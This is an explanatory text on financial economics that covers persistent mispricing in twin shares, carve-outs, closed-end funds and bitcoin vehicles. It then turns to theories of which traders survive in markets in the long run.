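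A market can be hard to beat even when its prices are wrong. Defenders of efficient markets often point out that professional investors rarely beat the market for long, but this does not show that prices are right. Shleifer and Vishny report that a diversified portfolio of shares with low prices relative to their companies' book value beat the S&P 500 index in only about 60 percent of years, but far more reliably over five-year periods. If each year is independent, a manager who follows this strategy has a 35 percent chance of trailing the index in at least two years out of three, and many clients would have left by then.

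Funds can reduce this danger by limiting withdrawals. Hombert and Thesmar (2014), in *Overcoming limits of arbitrage*, studied hedge funds from 1994 to 2007. They estimate that after a bad year, funds whose investors had to wait at least three months for their money earned 5.3 percentage points more the following year than funds with shorter waits. They found no clear difference after good years, as one would expect if the benefit comes from avoiding forced sales.

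The restrictions may not have caused the whole difference, because Hombert and Thesmar's model predicts that funds will adopt them when their trades are riskier and have more room to recover. Investors dislike having their money locked up with a manager who may turn out to be bad. On average, investors in the study's funds could withdraw a dollar after only three months, far less time than many mispricings take to disappear.

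## Mispricing in twin shares, carve-outs and closed-end funds

Economists usually can't tell whether the prices in a hard-to-beat market are right, because they don't know what a share is worth. A few unusual securities avoid this problem because the same cash flows, or nearly the same, trade at two different prices.

### The joint-hypothesis problem

Suppose shares in dull companies return 10 percent a year and shares in exciting ones return 6 percent. Investors may be paying too much for excitement, or the dull companies may be riskier in some way that investors reasonably dislike, in which case the extra 4 percentage points are fair payment for that risk. Eugene Fama concluded that nobody can test market efficiency by itself. Every test also assumes a model of what returns should be, so when a test fails, the model may be wrong. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem.

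Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, point out that a trader who buys the dull shares and shorts the exciting ones may have overlooked a risk that the existing prices already reflect.

The problem disappears if two securities pay their owners the same cash. By the law of one price, they should cost the same, whatever the correct price is. Gromb and Vayanos note that standard models all imply this law, even though they make different predictions about risk and return. A large gap between the two prices therefore shows that at least one is wrong, though it may not show which.

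### Royal Dutch and Shell

In 1907, Royal Dutch and the British company Shell Transport combined their businesses but kept separate shares. Royal Dutch's shareholders were entitled to 60 percent of the group's cash flows and Shell's to 40 percent. Royal Dutch's total market value should therefore have been 1.5 times Shell's.

De Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk (2009), in *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies*, compared the prices of 12 such pairs between 1980 and 2002. Royal Dutch was on average about 10 percent away from its proper price relative to Shell. It ranged from 30 percent too cheap to 22 percent too expensive (−36 to +20 percent in the logarithms the paper uses). In our example, Royal Dutch would have been worth about $84 billion at the low point instead of $120 billion. The gap exceeded 15 percent at some point in all 12 pairs.

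When a single company's shares trade in two countries, their prices typically differ by less than 1 percent, because a trader can buy the shares where they are cheaper, convert them and sell them almost at once. Nobody could convert a Royal Dutch share into a Shell share, so a trader who bet on the gap between their prices had to wait for it to close.

The price gap between twin shares depended partly on where each share traded. *Behavioral Finance and Investment Management* (2010) reports that Royal Dutch traded mainly in the United States and the Netherlands and was in the S&P 500, while Shell traded mainly in London. *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?* (Froot and Dabora, 1998) found that a share's price rose relative to its twin's when the market where it traded most went up. De Jong and colleagues confirmed this for all 12 pairs. Other things equal, when the British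 market rose by 1 percent, Shell gained about 0.5 percent on Royal Dutch. *The Characteristics and Trading Behaviour of Dual-listed Companies* (Bedi, Richards and Tennant, 2003) found the same pattern in three newer pairs of British and Australian companies.

Froot and Dabora tested several explanations that would make the gap reasonable, including currency movements, voting rights and the timing of dividends. Only differences in investors' taxes could explain any of the facts, and they could not explain all of them. De Jong and colleagues found no significant change in the gaps when Britain abolished its advance corporation tax, probably the most important tax change of the period. They also looked at pairs whose shares both traded in New York, in dollars and during the same hours, and found almost identical gaps.

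Local investor sentiment could produce this pattern, but so could rules that rational investors have to follow. A fund that tracked the S&P 500 had to hold Royal Dutch even when Shell was cheaper. Its manager was doing what the fund's investors had asked for, so twin shares are better evidence that prices were wrong than that any particular buyer was irrational.

### What a bet on the twins earned

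De Jong and colleagues calculated what a trader would have earned by buying the cheaper twin and shorting the other whenever the gap exceeded 10 percent. The trader closed the position when the gap fell to 5 percent, or earlier if a time limit ran out. These are the results for all 12 pairs, after trading costs:

| Time limit | Positions | Positions that lost money | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|---|
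| 1 month | 288 | 140 | 0.43% |
| 3 months | 184 | 57 | 1.06% |
| 1 year | 127 | 11 | 1.18% |
| None | 112 | 0 | 1.24% |

With a limit of one month, almost half the positions lost money. Without a limit, none did, partly because the calculation left out positions still open when the data ended. The longest position took 1,322 trading days, or about five years, to close.

Even a patient trader needed spare cash, because the gap could widen before it narrowed. The gap between Unilever's Dutch and British shares was about 10 percent in January 1980, widened to 39 percent by August 1981 and did not fall below 5 percent until May 1983. In 14 of the 127 positions with a one-year limit, the broker would have demanded more money and the trader would have had to close part of the bet at a loss. Long-Term Capital Management, which had a bet on Royal Dutch and Shell in the summer of 1998, had to reduce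 it when the gap was relatively large.

The bets were also more volatile than the stock market. Their returns had an annual standard deviation of about 31 percent, compared with 23 percent for the S&P 500. Almost none of this risk was related to the market, so it mattered mainly to specialists with few other bets.

Price gaps closed much faster once traders knew when they would end. Between 1996 and 2000, the companies behind six of the pairs announced that they would merge their two kinds of share into one. The gap between the French and Belgian shares of the bank Dexia fell from 9.2 to 0.1 percent in a day. The announcements gave arbitrageurs a date by which the prices would be equal, without any need for the companies' cash flows to change. The faster closing suggests that not knowing how long they would have to wait had been the main obstacle for arbitrageurs.

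Royal Dutch and Shell announced their merger in October 2004 and, according to Shell's *Share unification information archive*, completed it on July 20, 2005. By then the mispricing had largely faded. Levy and Yagil (2005), in *The informational content of article publication*, found that it gradually disappeared after academics published studies of it, and concluded that investors had learned from the research. But this took nine years, and there were other changes during that time, such as Royal Dutch leaving the S&P 500 in 2002, after which funds tracking the index no longer had to own it.

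### 3Com and Palm

Arbitrageurs can fail to correct an obvious mispricing even when its end date is near. On March 2, 2000, the network equipment maker 3Com sold about 5 percent of Palm, its handheld computer subsidiary, to the public. Such a partial sale is called a carve-out. 3Com planned to give the rest of Palm to its shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

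A 3Com share was therefore a claim on 1.525 Palm shares plus a piece of everything else that 3Com owned, including more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Palm closed at $95.06 on its first day, so a 3Com share should have cost at least

1.525 × $95.06 = $144.97.

3Com closed at $81.81, which implied that the rest of the company was worth about −$63 a share. Traders call the value of a parent company without its subsidiary the stub value. For 3Com as a whole, the stub value was −$22 billion, although the business was profitable and a share cannot be worth less than zero.

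Suppose a trader had bought 200 shares of 3Com for $16,362, borrowed 305 shares of Palm and sold them for $28,993. When 3Com distributed its stake in Palm, the trader would have received 305 Palm shares to return to the lender. The trader would have kept $12,631, minus the cost of borrowing, and 200 shares in the rest of 3Com.

Newspapers explained the mispricing the next day, but it lasted for about two months. Arbitrage was difficult mainly because few Palm shares were available to borrow. Only the small part of Palm that 3Com had sold was trading, and many of the brokers and institutions that controlled those shares had agreed not to lend them immediately. Much of the rest belonged to individuals, whose shares rarely reach the lending market. Lamont and Thaler cite a borrowing fee that reached 35 percent a year.

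Short sales rose from 19 percent of Palm's publicly traded shares in the first month to 45 percent in the second and 148 percent in July. The total can exceed 100 percent because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it again. As short sellers put more shares on the market, the stub value rose. It turned positive when the tax authorities approved the plan and 3Com announced the distribution date.

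Option prices support the view that Palm was too expensive, rather than 3Com too cheap. An option is a right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, and a trader can combine options to match the result of owning the share. Two weeks after the sale, Palm cost $55.25, while a combination of options equivalent to owning it until November cost $42.62. Traders who used options to short Palm could get only $39.12. At that price, the rest of 3Com was worth about $1.56 a share instead of −$16.26. Small investors could have saved 23 percent by using options, so it is hard to see why they bought the shares unless they didn't know about options or planned to resell within days.

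Many Palm buyers resold within days. On an average day in the first few weeks, traders exchanged 19 percent of Palm's available shares, compared with under 5 percent of 3Com's. Because dealers' trades count twice, real turnover was about half these figures. People who expect to resell a share at a higher price within days may not care that a cheaper version will be available by the end of the year.

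### How common the problem is

Lamont and Thaler searched for every American carve-out between 1995 and 2000 in which the parent sold less than 20 percent of a subsidiary and promised to distribute the rest to its own shareholders. They found 18. Six had clearly negative stubs, and all six subsidiaries were technology companies. Buying the parent and shorting the subsidiary would have earned an average of 33 percent by the distribution date, if the trader could have borrowed the subsidiary's shares at no cost.

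The six cases are a tiny part of the stock market, but Lamont and Thaler argue that they matter because these prices should have been especially easy to get right, since anyone who could multiply by 1.5 could see the mistake. The mistakes were also unusually hard to correct, though, because these shares were hard to borrow, while most large companies' shares are cheap to borrow. The cases show that an obvious mistake can survive if nobody can bet against it, but we can't infer from them how often large companies' shares are mispriced.

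The mispricing in a negative stub is less certain to disappear if the parent hasn't promised to distribute the subsidiary's shares. Mark Mitchell, Todd Pulvino and Erik Stafford (2002) studied 82 negative stubs, cases in which a company was worth less than its stake in a subsidiary. In 30 percent of them, something broke the link between the two companies before the gap closed. Suppose a trader pays $80 for a parent that owns $100 of a subsidiary, and shorts $100 of the subsidiary. If another company then buys the parent for $70 while the subsidiary rises to $120, the trader loses $10 on the parent and $20 on the short. A specialist in these trades would have earned about 50 percent more if the prices had converged smoothly.

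### Closed-end funds

An ordinary mutual fund buys back its shares for the value of the assets behind them. A closed-end fund doesn't, so an owner who wants cash has to sell to another investor. If a closed-end fund holds $100 of assets per share, its shares trade at a 10 percent discount when their price is $90 and at a 10 percent premium when it is $110.

Most American closed-end funds have followed a similar cycle. Investors might pay $10 for a new share, of which about 70 cents goes to fees and selling costs, so the shares start at a premium to the fund's assets. Within a few months, the typical stock fund of the 1980s had fallen to a discount of about 10 percent. At that discount, a share backed by $9.30 of assets sells for $8.37, so the first buyers have lost 16 percent even if the assets haven't changed in value. The discount then fluctuates for years. If the fund liquidates or becomes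 an ordinary mutual fund, the price rises to the value of the assets.

Charles Lee, Andrei Shleifer and Richard Thaler (1991) explained this cycle by the changing mood of individual investors, who own most closed-end funds. Professionals, they argued, demand a discount as compensation for noise-trader risk. If so, the discounts of different funds should rise and fall together, even when the funds hold different assets. Promoters should start new funds when investors are optimistic and discounts are small, and discounts should shrink when other shares popular with individuals do well. Lee and his colleagues found all three patterns, using small companies' shares as the ones popular with individuals. Nai-Fu Chen, Raymond Kan and Merton Miller replied in 1993 that the link between discounts and small companies' returns was weak and depended on the period.

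Arbitrage costs help explain which funds have large gaps between price and asset value. Jeffrey Pontiff (1996) found larger gaps when a fund was small, paid low dividends or held a portfolio that was hard to copy, and when interest rates were high. Each of these makes it riskier or more expensive to hold a bet that the gap will close. Together they explained about a quarter of the variation in the size of the gap.

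### When a discount may be fair

A closed-end fund isn't quite identical to its assets, because its managers take fees. Suppose a fund pays its investors 4 percent of its assets every year and its managers 1 percent, and the managers add nothing. All of the fund's wealth eventually goes to one group or the other, so the investors' share is worth

4/(4 + 1) = 80 percent of the assets,

and the fund should trade at a discount of 20 percent. If the managers can add 1 percent a year through skill, the discount should be zero.

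Jonathan Berk and Richard Stanton (2007) used this trade-off to explain the cycle without assuming that investors make mistakes. Investors in a new fund don't know how good its manager is. If the manager turns out to be skilled, they will soon demand higher pay or leave, so investors keep little of the benefit. If the manager is bad, the contract makes them hard to remove, so the fund falls to a discount. A new fund may therefore be worth its initial price, even though most funds later trade below the value of their assets.

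In the theory of Martin Cherkes, Jacob Sagi and Stanton (2009), investors pay for convenience. Some assets, such as the bonds of small towns, are expensive for an individual to trade, and a fund makes trading them cheaper. The fund trades at a premium when this convenience is worth more than the fees, and that is also when promoters will start new funds.

These theories bring back the joint-hypothesis problem, because the right discount depends on how much skill and convenience are worth. They explain why discounts exist and why new funds appear in waves. But a loss of 16 percent within a few months is harder to justify, because skill or convenience worth a percent or two a year can't make up for it that quickly. Fees also change much more slowly than discounts. Fees and convenience probably determine the typical discount, while investors' moods move prices around it.

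### Private technology shares and bitcoin

Destiny Tech100, a closed-end fund that owned stakes in private technology companies such as SpaceX, started trading in New York in March 2024. Its assets were worth about $5 a share. In April the share price briefly exceeded $100, about 20 times the value of the assets, and by the summer it had fallen by roughly 90%.

Ordinary investors could not easily buy SpaceX shares, so they had a reason to pay a premium for the fund. The value of private companies is also an estimate. But a price of $100 would have been justified only if the whole portfolio was worth 20 times its estimated value, or if access to it was worth 19 times that value.

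Bitcoin is easier to value because it has a public price. The Grayscale Bitcoin Trust issued shares backed by bitcoin but would not redeem them for it. When the shares traded at a premium, hedge funds bought new ones from the trust at the value of the underlying bitcoin and sold them after a six-month ban on resale. The premium became a discount in early 2021, which left anyone still waiting to sell with a loss, and the discount reached almost 50 percent in December 2022. In January 2024, the trust became an exchange-traded fund, whose shares large traders can exchange for its assets, and the discount almost vanished. As with the twin shares, the gap closed once traders had a reliable way to turn one claim into the other.

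Investors could now buy bitcoin through such funds at close to its market price. But in November 2024 the shares of MicroStrategy, a software company that had put most of its money into bitcoin, cost about three times as much as the bitcoin it owned. The company responded by selling more shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares, each backed by $1 of bitcoin but selling for $3. If it sells 50 new shares and spends the $150 on bitcoin, it has $250 of bitcoin and 150 shares, or $1.67 of bitcoin a share. The old shareholders gain 67 cents of bitcoin a share, and the new shareholders have paid $3 for each share backed by $1.67 of bitcoin.

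Defenders of the premium argued that such gains were a reason to pay it, since each sale of new shares increased the amount of bitcoin per share. That works only while new buyers pay more for the shares than the bitcoin behind them is worth. By late 2025, the ordinary shares of the company, now called Strategy, were worth less in total than its bitcoin, though lenders and preferred shareholders also had claims on the company. The short seller Jim Chanos, who had bought bitcoin and bet against the company's shares, closed his position that November, after most of the premium had disappeared.

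### Who lost and who profited

An investor who bought Palm at the end of its first day and held it until just before the distribution lost 61 percent, while one who bought 3Com instead lost 17 percent. 3Com gained little from Palm's high price, because the first buyers had paid $38 a share. Their shares were worth about $1.5 billion more by that evening, so the clearest winners were first buyers who sold that day. People who lent Palm shares collected high fees, and Lamont himself made money by trading on some of the price gaps in these carve-outs.

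Such losses are too small to remove many people from the market. An investor who puts 5 percent of their savings into Palm and loses 61 percent of that investment has lost 3 percent of their savings, which they can replace from their wages.

The loss could be even smaller with twin shares. Suppose an investor pays $120 for Royal Dutch shares that should cost $100 and pay a dividend of $4 a year. The dividend yield is 3.3 percent instead of 4 percent. If the shares are still 20 percent overpriced when the investor sells, the mistake has cost only about 0.7 percentage points of return a year. Investors who cause a mispricing therefore lose little if it persists, because they can sell at the same premium they paid.

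The gaps closed because people could borrow more shares, companies issued new shares or merged two kinds of share into one, or a trust began to exchange its shares for its assets. None of this required the mistaken buyers to run out of money. We don't know whether they learned from their losses, because these studies tracked prices and total holdings rather than individual investors over time.

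## Which traders keep their wealth in the long run

A loss of 0.7 percentage points a year is hard to notice, but over a century it would leave an investor with about half the wealth of someone who avoided it. Small losses could therefore remove mistaken traders who stay in the market long enough. Economists who study this ask which traders survive, meaning whose share of total wealth or consumption doesn't shrink to zero in the long run.

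A high average return doesn't guarantee survival, as in the example of the strategy that multiplied money by either 1.8 or 0.4. Survival is also different from price impact, which is the effect a group of traders has on prices. That effect can last longer than the group's wealth.

### Overconfident traders who take more risk

In De Long and colleagues' 1990 model, each generation of traders started with new money. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues instead followed wealth over the long run. Their noise traders misjudge how much returns vary and are too few to affect prices. Some of them are almost certain to end up with most of the wealth, even though they take too much risk and spend more than rational investors.

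Suppose shares return 6 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20 percent. An investor who keeps a fraction w of their wealth in shares will typically see it grow faster than the safe asset by

0.06w − 0.02w²

a year. The second term is the damage that volatility does to compound growth. A cautious investor who knows the odds might keep half their money in shares and gain 2.5 percentage points a year. An equally cautious investor who thinks the variance is half its true size will put everything into shares and gain 4 points. After 100 years, the overconfident investor has about a 93 percent chance of being richer, and after 400 years the chance is 99.9 percent.

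An investor overconfident enough to think the variance is less than a fifth of its true size will borrow so much to buy shares that their wealth grows more slowly than the cautious investor's. Even the moderately overconfident investor, like the noise traders in the 1990 model, is worse off by their own standards.

### The Kelly rule

In this example, growth is fastest when w is 1.5. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, is to choose the bet that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm matters because each year's result multiplies what the trader already has. The logarithms of the yearly results therefore add up, and over many years their average determines who is ahead.

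In 1992, Blume and Easley tested the Kelly rule in a market where traders' bets affect prices. Coury and Sciubba summarize the result in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (2009). If everyone saves at the same rate, traders with accurate beliefs who follow the Kelly rule gain wealth faster than anyone else and eventually set the prices. An investor with accurate beliefs but a different attitude to risk can be driven out of the market, while one whose mistakes happen to produce nearly the Kelly bets can survive.

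For example, in a market for bets on a fair coin, traders spend all their wealth before each toss on two kinds of ticket, one paying $1 on heads and the other $1 on tails. The fraction of wealth a Kelly bettor spends on heads equals the probability they give heads, whatever the tickets cost. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, call this betting one's beliefs.

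An accurate trader therefore puts 50 percent on heads, and one who thinks heads has a probability of 0.6 puts 60 percent on it. Both pay the same price, so the ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to the accurate trader's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, when heads comes up and by 0.8 when tails does. One toss of each kind multiplies the ratio by 0.96, a loss of about 2 percent a toss, so the ratio halves in about 34 tosses.

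The rate of loss is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs, which measures how far they are from the truth. If p(s) is the true probability of outcome s and q(s) is the trader's estimate, it equals

I = Σ p(s) × ln[p(s)/q(s)].

Here it is 0.0204. It is zero only for perfectly accurate beliefs.

### A market that learns like a Bayesian

The price of a heads ticket in this market is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If the two traders start equally rich, the price starts at 55 cents. After a toss of heads, the mistaken trader owns 54.5 percent of the wealth, and the price rises to 55.45 cents.

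Blume and Easley (2006) point out in *The Market Organism* that a statistician would do the same calculation. A Bayesian who thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased, landing heads 60 percent of the time, would respond to seeing heads by raising the probability that it is biased from 50 to 54.5 percent. The market makes the same adjustment without any trader changing their mind, because wealth moves toward those whose beliefs better predicted the result.

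Market selection can only favor beliefs that some trader already holds. Suppose two equally rich and equally patient traders bet on a fair coin, and one thinks the probability of heads is 0.6 while the other thinks it is 0.45. A claim that pays $1 on heads starts at 52.5 cents. The second trader is closer to the truth, so she gradually gains almost all the wealth and the price settles at 45 cents. Selection has made the price less accurate, because the two traders' errors no longer partly offset each other.

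*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* (2019) shows that when traders naively adjust their beliefs toward market prices, those prices can become more accurate than the beliefs of the most accurate trader.

### Patience can outweigh accuracy

Traders in the coin market reinvest everything. In Alvaro Sandroni's 2000 model, traders choose how much to save, and their attitudes to risk no longer affect whether they survive. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this result to all economies in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. These include economies with complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible future event.

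Survival then depends only on beliefs and on patience. Let β be a trader's discount factor, the weight they put on consumption one period later. In the coin market, where each toss is independent of the others, a trader's survival index is

ln β − I.

A trader whose index is lower than somebody else's vanishes.

The proof compares two traders after some sequence of t tosses. Both can buy consumption for that sequence at the same price, and each buys until one more unit is worth just what it costs. The value of that unit to a trader is proportional to βᵗ × P × u′(c), where P is the probability the trader gave the sequence and u′(c) is the extra utility from consuming a little more than c. Setting the two values in proportion gives

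u₂′(c₂)/u₁′(c₁) = constant × (β₁/β₂)ᵗ × (P₁/P₂).

In the long run, the logarithm of the right-hand side grows each period by trader 1's index minus trader 2's. If trader 1 has the lower index, the ratio shrinks toward zero. Total consumption is limited, so trader 2's marginal utility cannot fall to zero. The ratio can therefore approach zero only if u₁′ grows without limit, which means that trader 1's consumption shrinks toward zero.

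Suppose the trader who puts the chance of heads at 0.6 has a discount factor of 0.98, while the accurate trader's is 0.95. Their indexes are −0.041 and −0.051, so the mistaken trader ends up with almost all the wealth. With logarithmic utility, the mistaken trader's consumption relative to the other's doubles about every 65 tosses, and the price of a heads ticket approaches 60 cents. The accurate trader's decline isn't a mistake, since that trader prefers to spend early.

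Blume and Easley also show that a trader with the highest index can still hold little wealth most of the time. Suppose two equally patient traders put the chance of heads at 0.6 and 0.4, and their indexes are equal. Wealth shifts to the first during runs of heads and to the second during runs of tails, and these swings grow wider over time. Now add a trader with accurate beliefs who is just impatient enough to have the same index. This trader has a substantial share only when the numbers of heads and tails so far are nearly equal, which keeps happening forever but in a smaller and smaller fraction of periods.

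### Competition among traders who learn

Real traders revise their beliefs, but they may not survive even if they eventually reach the truth. Easley and colleagues measure a learner's performance by its regret, which is the log wealth that the best fixed bet in hindsight would have produced minus the learner's own log wealth. If a fair coin comes up heads in 520 of 1,000 tosses, the best fixed bet would have been to put 52 percent of wealth on heads and the rest on tails each time. Even a trader who knew the coin was fair, and so split the bet evenly, would have ended up with less than half as much.

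Two traders in the same market are measured against the same benchmark, so the difference between their regrets determines the ratio of their wealth. Easley and colleagues prove that a trader survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount.

A trader can learn the truth and still lose nearly all its wealth relative to another trader. Suppose two Bayesians bet on a fair coin. The first considers only three possible biases, including the correct one, while the second considers every possible bias. Both end up with correct beliefs, but the second trader's regret grows with half the logarithm of the number of tosses. Its relative wealth therefore shrinks toward zero, though extremely slowly, falling to about a tenth each time the number of tosses increases a hundredfold. The same happens to traders who use "no-regret" algorithms, which computer scientists designed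 to keep average regret close to zero without any assumptions about the coin.

Considering only a short list of probabilities is a large advantage if the list includes the true one, but otherwise the trader loses in the long run. If the first Bayesian considers only 0.4 and 0.51, it settles on 0.51 and keeps losing at a steady rate. The loss is so small that the open-minded trader would typically need about 20,000 tosses to catch up, but after that it stays ahead. Easley and colleagues found that small random errors in applying Bayes' rule also lead to steady losses.

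A change in the world can hurt a successful Bayesian too. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, a trader who started out undecided between a 0.5 and a 0.6 chance of heads considers 0.6 about 700 million times less likely than 0.5. If the chance then changes to 0.6, the trader needs roughly another 1,000 tosses to take the change seriously. Easley and colleagues propose never letting the probability of any model fall too close to zero. This does little harm while conditions are stable and speeds up recovery when they change.

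These results assume a limited number of traders. Massari (2014) found in *Market Selection in Large Economies* that with a continuum of traders, attitudes to risk affect survival again and the market sometimes selects against traders with correct beliefs. If 52 percent of coin tosses have come up heads, a large enough crowd will always include someone who happened to believe the probability of heads was 0.52. Prices still become accurate in Massari's model, presumably because the luckiest beliefs get closer to the truth as the number of tosses grows.

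### Mistakes that nobody can bet against

The theorem needs complete markets because accurate traders take money from mistaken ones by betting against them. Suppose tomorrow may be sunny, cloudy or rainy, but people can trade only a safe bond and a ticket that pays if it is sunny. Suppose also that a farmer earns the same on cloudy and rainy days, and is right about the chance of sun but greatly overestimates the chance of rain. The farmer will trade exactly as someone with accurate beliefs would, so the market can't remove the mistake.

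Such a mistake is harmless, but Coury and Sciubba show that mistakes that affect prices can also survive, even among impatient traders. Suppose people can trade only a bond. An impatient worker who exaggerates the risk of losing their job may decide not to borrow, so they live on their wages and never lose anything to a better-informed lender. With accurate beliefs, they would borrow and push up the interest rate, and might eventually owe most of their income to lenders. Coury and Sciubba also cite work by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay, in which traders with correct beliefs can vanish when markets are incomplete.

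Nobody can insure against every event in a real economy, and wages are among the hardest things to insure.

### When growing wealth changes attitudes to risk

Even complete markets may fail to remove mistaken traders if the economy keeps growing. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) found that when traders differ only in their beliefs, markets remove the mistaken ones if either total consumption or relative risk aversion is bounded. Relative risk aversion measures how much people dislike gambling a given percentage of their consumption.

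Suppose instead that people dislike a $1,000 gamble equally whether they are rich or poor. Their relative risk aversion then rises in proportion to their consumption. The two coin traders' disagreement produces a gap in consumption that grows by a fixed amount per toss, about 0.02 in suitably chosen units. If total consumption starts at 1 and grows by 2 percent a period, the mistaken trader's share falls from 50 percent to about 31 percent by period 50. After that, total consumption grows proportionally faster than the gap, and the share is back to 49 percent by period 300.

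Few people are this cautious, since a billionaire would have to fear losing $1,000 as much as a clerk does. But Kogan and colleagues show that in a steadily growing economy, a much slower rise in relative risk aversion is enough for a mistaken trader to survive. The models with constant relative risk aversion that economists often use for convenience are therefore a special case. Selection also largely worked in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011), where traders learn and care about how their consumption compares with other people's.

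The usual models also tie a person's dislike of risk to their willingness to postpone consumption. Recursive preferences separate the two. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (2011), by Jaroslav Borovička, shows that accurate and mistaken traders can then both survive, or luck can determine which of them takes over. A mistaken trader who has lost most of their money may still expect large profits from betting against everyone else. If that expectation makes them save more, their wealth can recover.

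Selection can also fail among traders who follow simple rules. Bottazzi, Dindo and Giachini (2016), in *Long-run Heterogeneity in an Exchange Economy with Fixed-Mix Traders*, studied investors who divide their money among assets in fixed proportions, based on the dividends they expect. Investors with different beliefs generally coexisted, and prices kept fluctuating as wealth moved between them.

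### How slowly mistaken investors lose their wealth

A coin can be tossed every minute, but evidence about the stock market or the economy arrives slowly. For a Kelly bettor who misjudges the average return on shares by d, when returns have a standard deviation of s, relative wealth typically shrinks at a rate of

d²/(2s²)

a year. An investor who overestimates the return by 2 percentage points, when the standard deviation is 20, loses 0.5 percent a year. Their relative wealth takes about 140 years to halve and more than 900 to fall to 1 percent.

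The same randomness makes the mistake hard for the investor to notice. Even with 140 years of returns, the investor could estimate the true average only to within about 1.7 percentage points either way, so an error of 2 points would barely show. A mistaken belief can't reliably shrink an investor's share of wealth much faster than a statistician could detect the mistake.

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, examined investors who are wrong about how fast the economy grows. If all investors have identical preferences, those with incorrect beliefs can't survive, but Yan found that with realistic parameters their elimination is "excessively slow." Slight differences in preferences can also reverse the outcome. In our example, a discount factor of 0.985 instead of 0.98 would offset the 0.5 percent annual loss. Investors' preferences are unlikely to match that closely, so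 we can infer little from the theorem about who will own most shares 50 years from now.

Traders who make many unrelated bets every day reveal their errors much sooner. Selection should therefore work better against bad short-term trading than against a wrong opinion about the long-run return on shares.

### Moving prices with almost no money

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003) showed in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that mistaken traders can still affect prices after losing most of their wealth, because a small amount of money can have a large effect if a trader concentrates it on unlikely events. Economists had long assumed that such traders stopped affecting prices once their wealth was gone.

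Suppose an economy will produce 100 units of goods next year, or 1 unit if there is a disaster. The true chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000. All traders have logarithmic utility, so those who know the true chance spend 0.01 percent of their wealth on claims that pay only in a disaster. If a pessimist who puts the chance at 10 percent acquires 1 percent of all wealth and spends a tenth of it on disaster claims, total spending on them rises elevenfold. A bond that pays 1 unit either way becomes more valuable relative to shares, which pay almost nothing in a disaster. The pessimist, with only 1 percent of the wealth, lowers the price of all the shares together by 9 percent, from 99 bonds to about 90.

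In Kogan and colleagues' model, traders consume only on a final date. In one example, a rational trader and a pessimist each start with half the wealth, and the pessimist underestimates yearly growth by about 13 percentage points. If growth is neither lucky nor unlucky, by year 20 of a 30-year economy the pessimist has 56 cents for every $100 the rational trader has. In a 400-year version, the rational trader almost certainly owns nearly everything by year 100. Yet over a wide range of outcomes, the stock's volatility at that point is about 90 percent a year, compared with 18 percent without the pessimist. These figures depend on the pessimist's enormous error, but the pessimist's wealth shrinks much faster than the effect on prices.

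Price impact also changes who survives. De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that a small group of mistaken traders could regain wealth because rational traders would set the prices it faced. Kogan and colleagues compared this reasoning with the full solution of their own model. If relative risk aversion is 3 and growth has a standard deviation of 18 percent, the reasoning implies that both kinds of trader survive when the mistaken ones overestimate growth by between 8 and 39 percentage points. In the full solution, only one kind survives. Optimists who overestimate growth by less than about 13 points drive out the rational traders, while greater optimists and all pessimists do not survive.

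Moderate optimists can win here for much the same reason as in the 1991 paper. They take risks that rational traders avoid, and nobody consumes along the way, so saving decisions can't offset this advantage. In a 2009 paper that allows consumption throughout, Kogan and colleagues found that if relative risk aversion is bounded, traders who vanish also lose their influence on the prices of claims on individual events. They might still affect the prices of some long-lived assets, which can depend on many very unlikely events. If relative risk aversion is unbounded, traders can vanish but keep their influence, or survive without any.

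### What the market selects among

The survival theorems cover only traders who maximize expected utility given their own beliefs. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) defines rational traders this way, so the trader who bets on 0.6 counts as rational too. The theorems therefore show which beliefs and preferences survive among expected-utility maximizers, and can't be evidence that markets turn other agents into maximizers.

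They don't even establish that the losers made a mistake. Kogan and colleagues note that a trader with wrong beliefs behaves like one who knows the true probabilities but values money more after some events than after others. Someone who knows the coin is fair, but finds a dollar 1.5 times as useful after heads as after tails, will also put 60 percent of their wealth on heads and will lose money just as quickly.

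## Whether markets punish inconsistent preferences

Economists have extended the survival analysis to two kinds of trader who don't maximize expected utility: those who dislike unknown odds and those who are especially sensitive to losses.

### Traders who dislike unknown odds

Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, while another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colors. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether the winning color is red or black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify both preferences, because red and black can't both make up less than half of it. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

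In one common model, an ambiguity-averse person considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by whichever is worst for that option. *Living with ambiguity* (Condie, 2008) shows that, under a technical condition, such investors almost surely vanish if the economy's total output is uncertain and the market includes an expected-utility maximizer with correct beliefs.

For example, suppose a village's herds double in good years and stay the same size in bad ones, and good and bad years are equally likely. One herder knows only that the chance of a good year is between 40 and 60 percent. The worst case for him is 40 percent, so he trades as if that were the true figure, giving up animals in good years in return for extra ones in bad years. If his neighbors know the odds and set the prices, and everyone has logarithmic utility, his herd grows by 60 percent in good years and 20 percent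 in bad ones. His herd keeps growing, but relative to theirs it halves about every 34 years, as fast as the wealth of the coin trader who was off by 10 percentage points.

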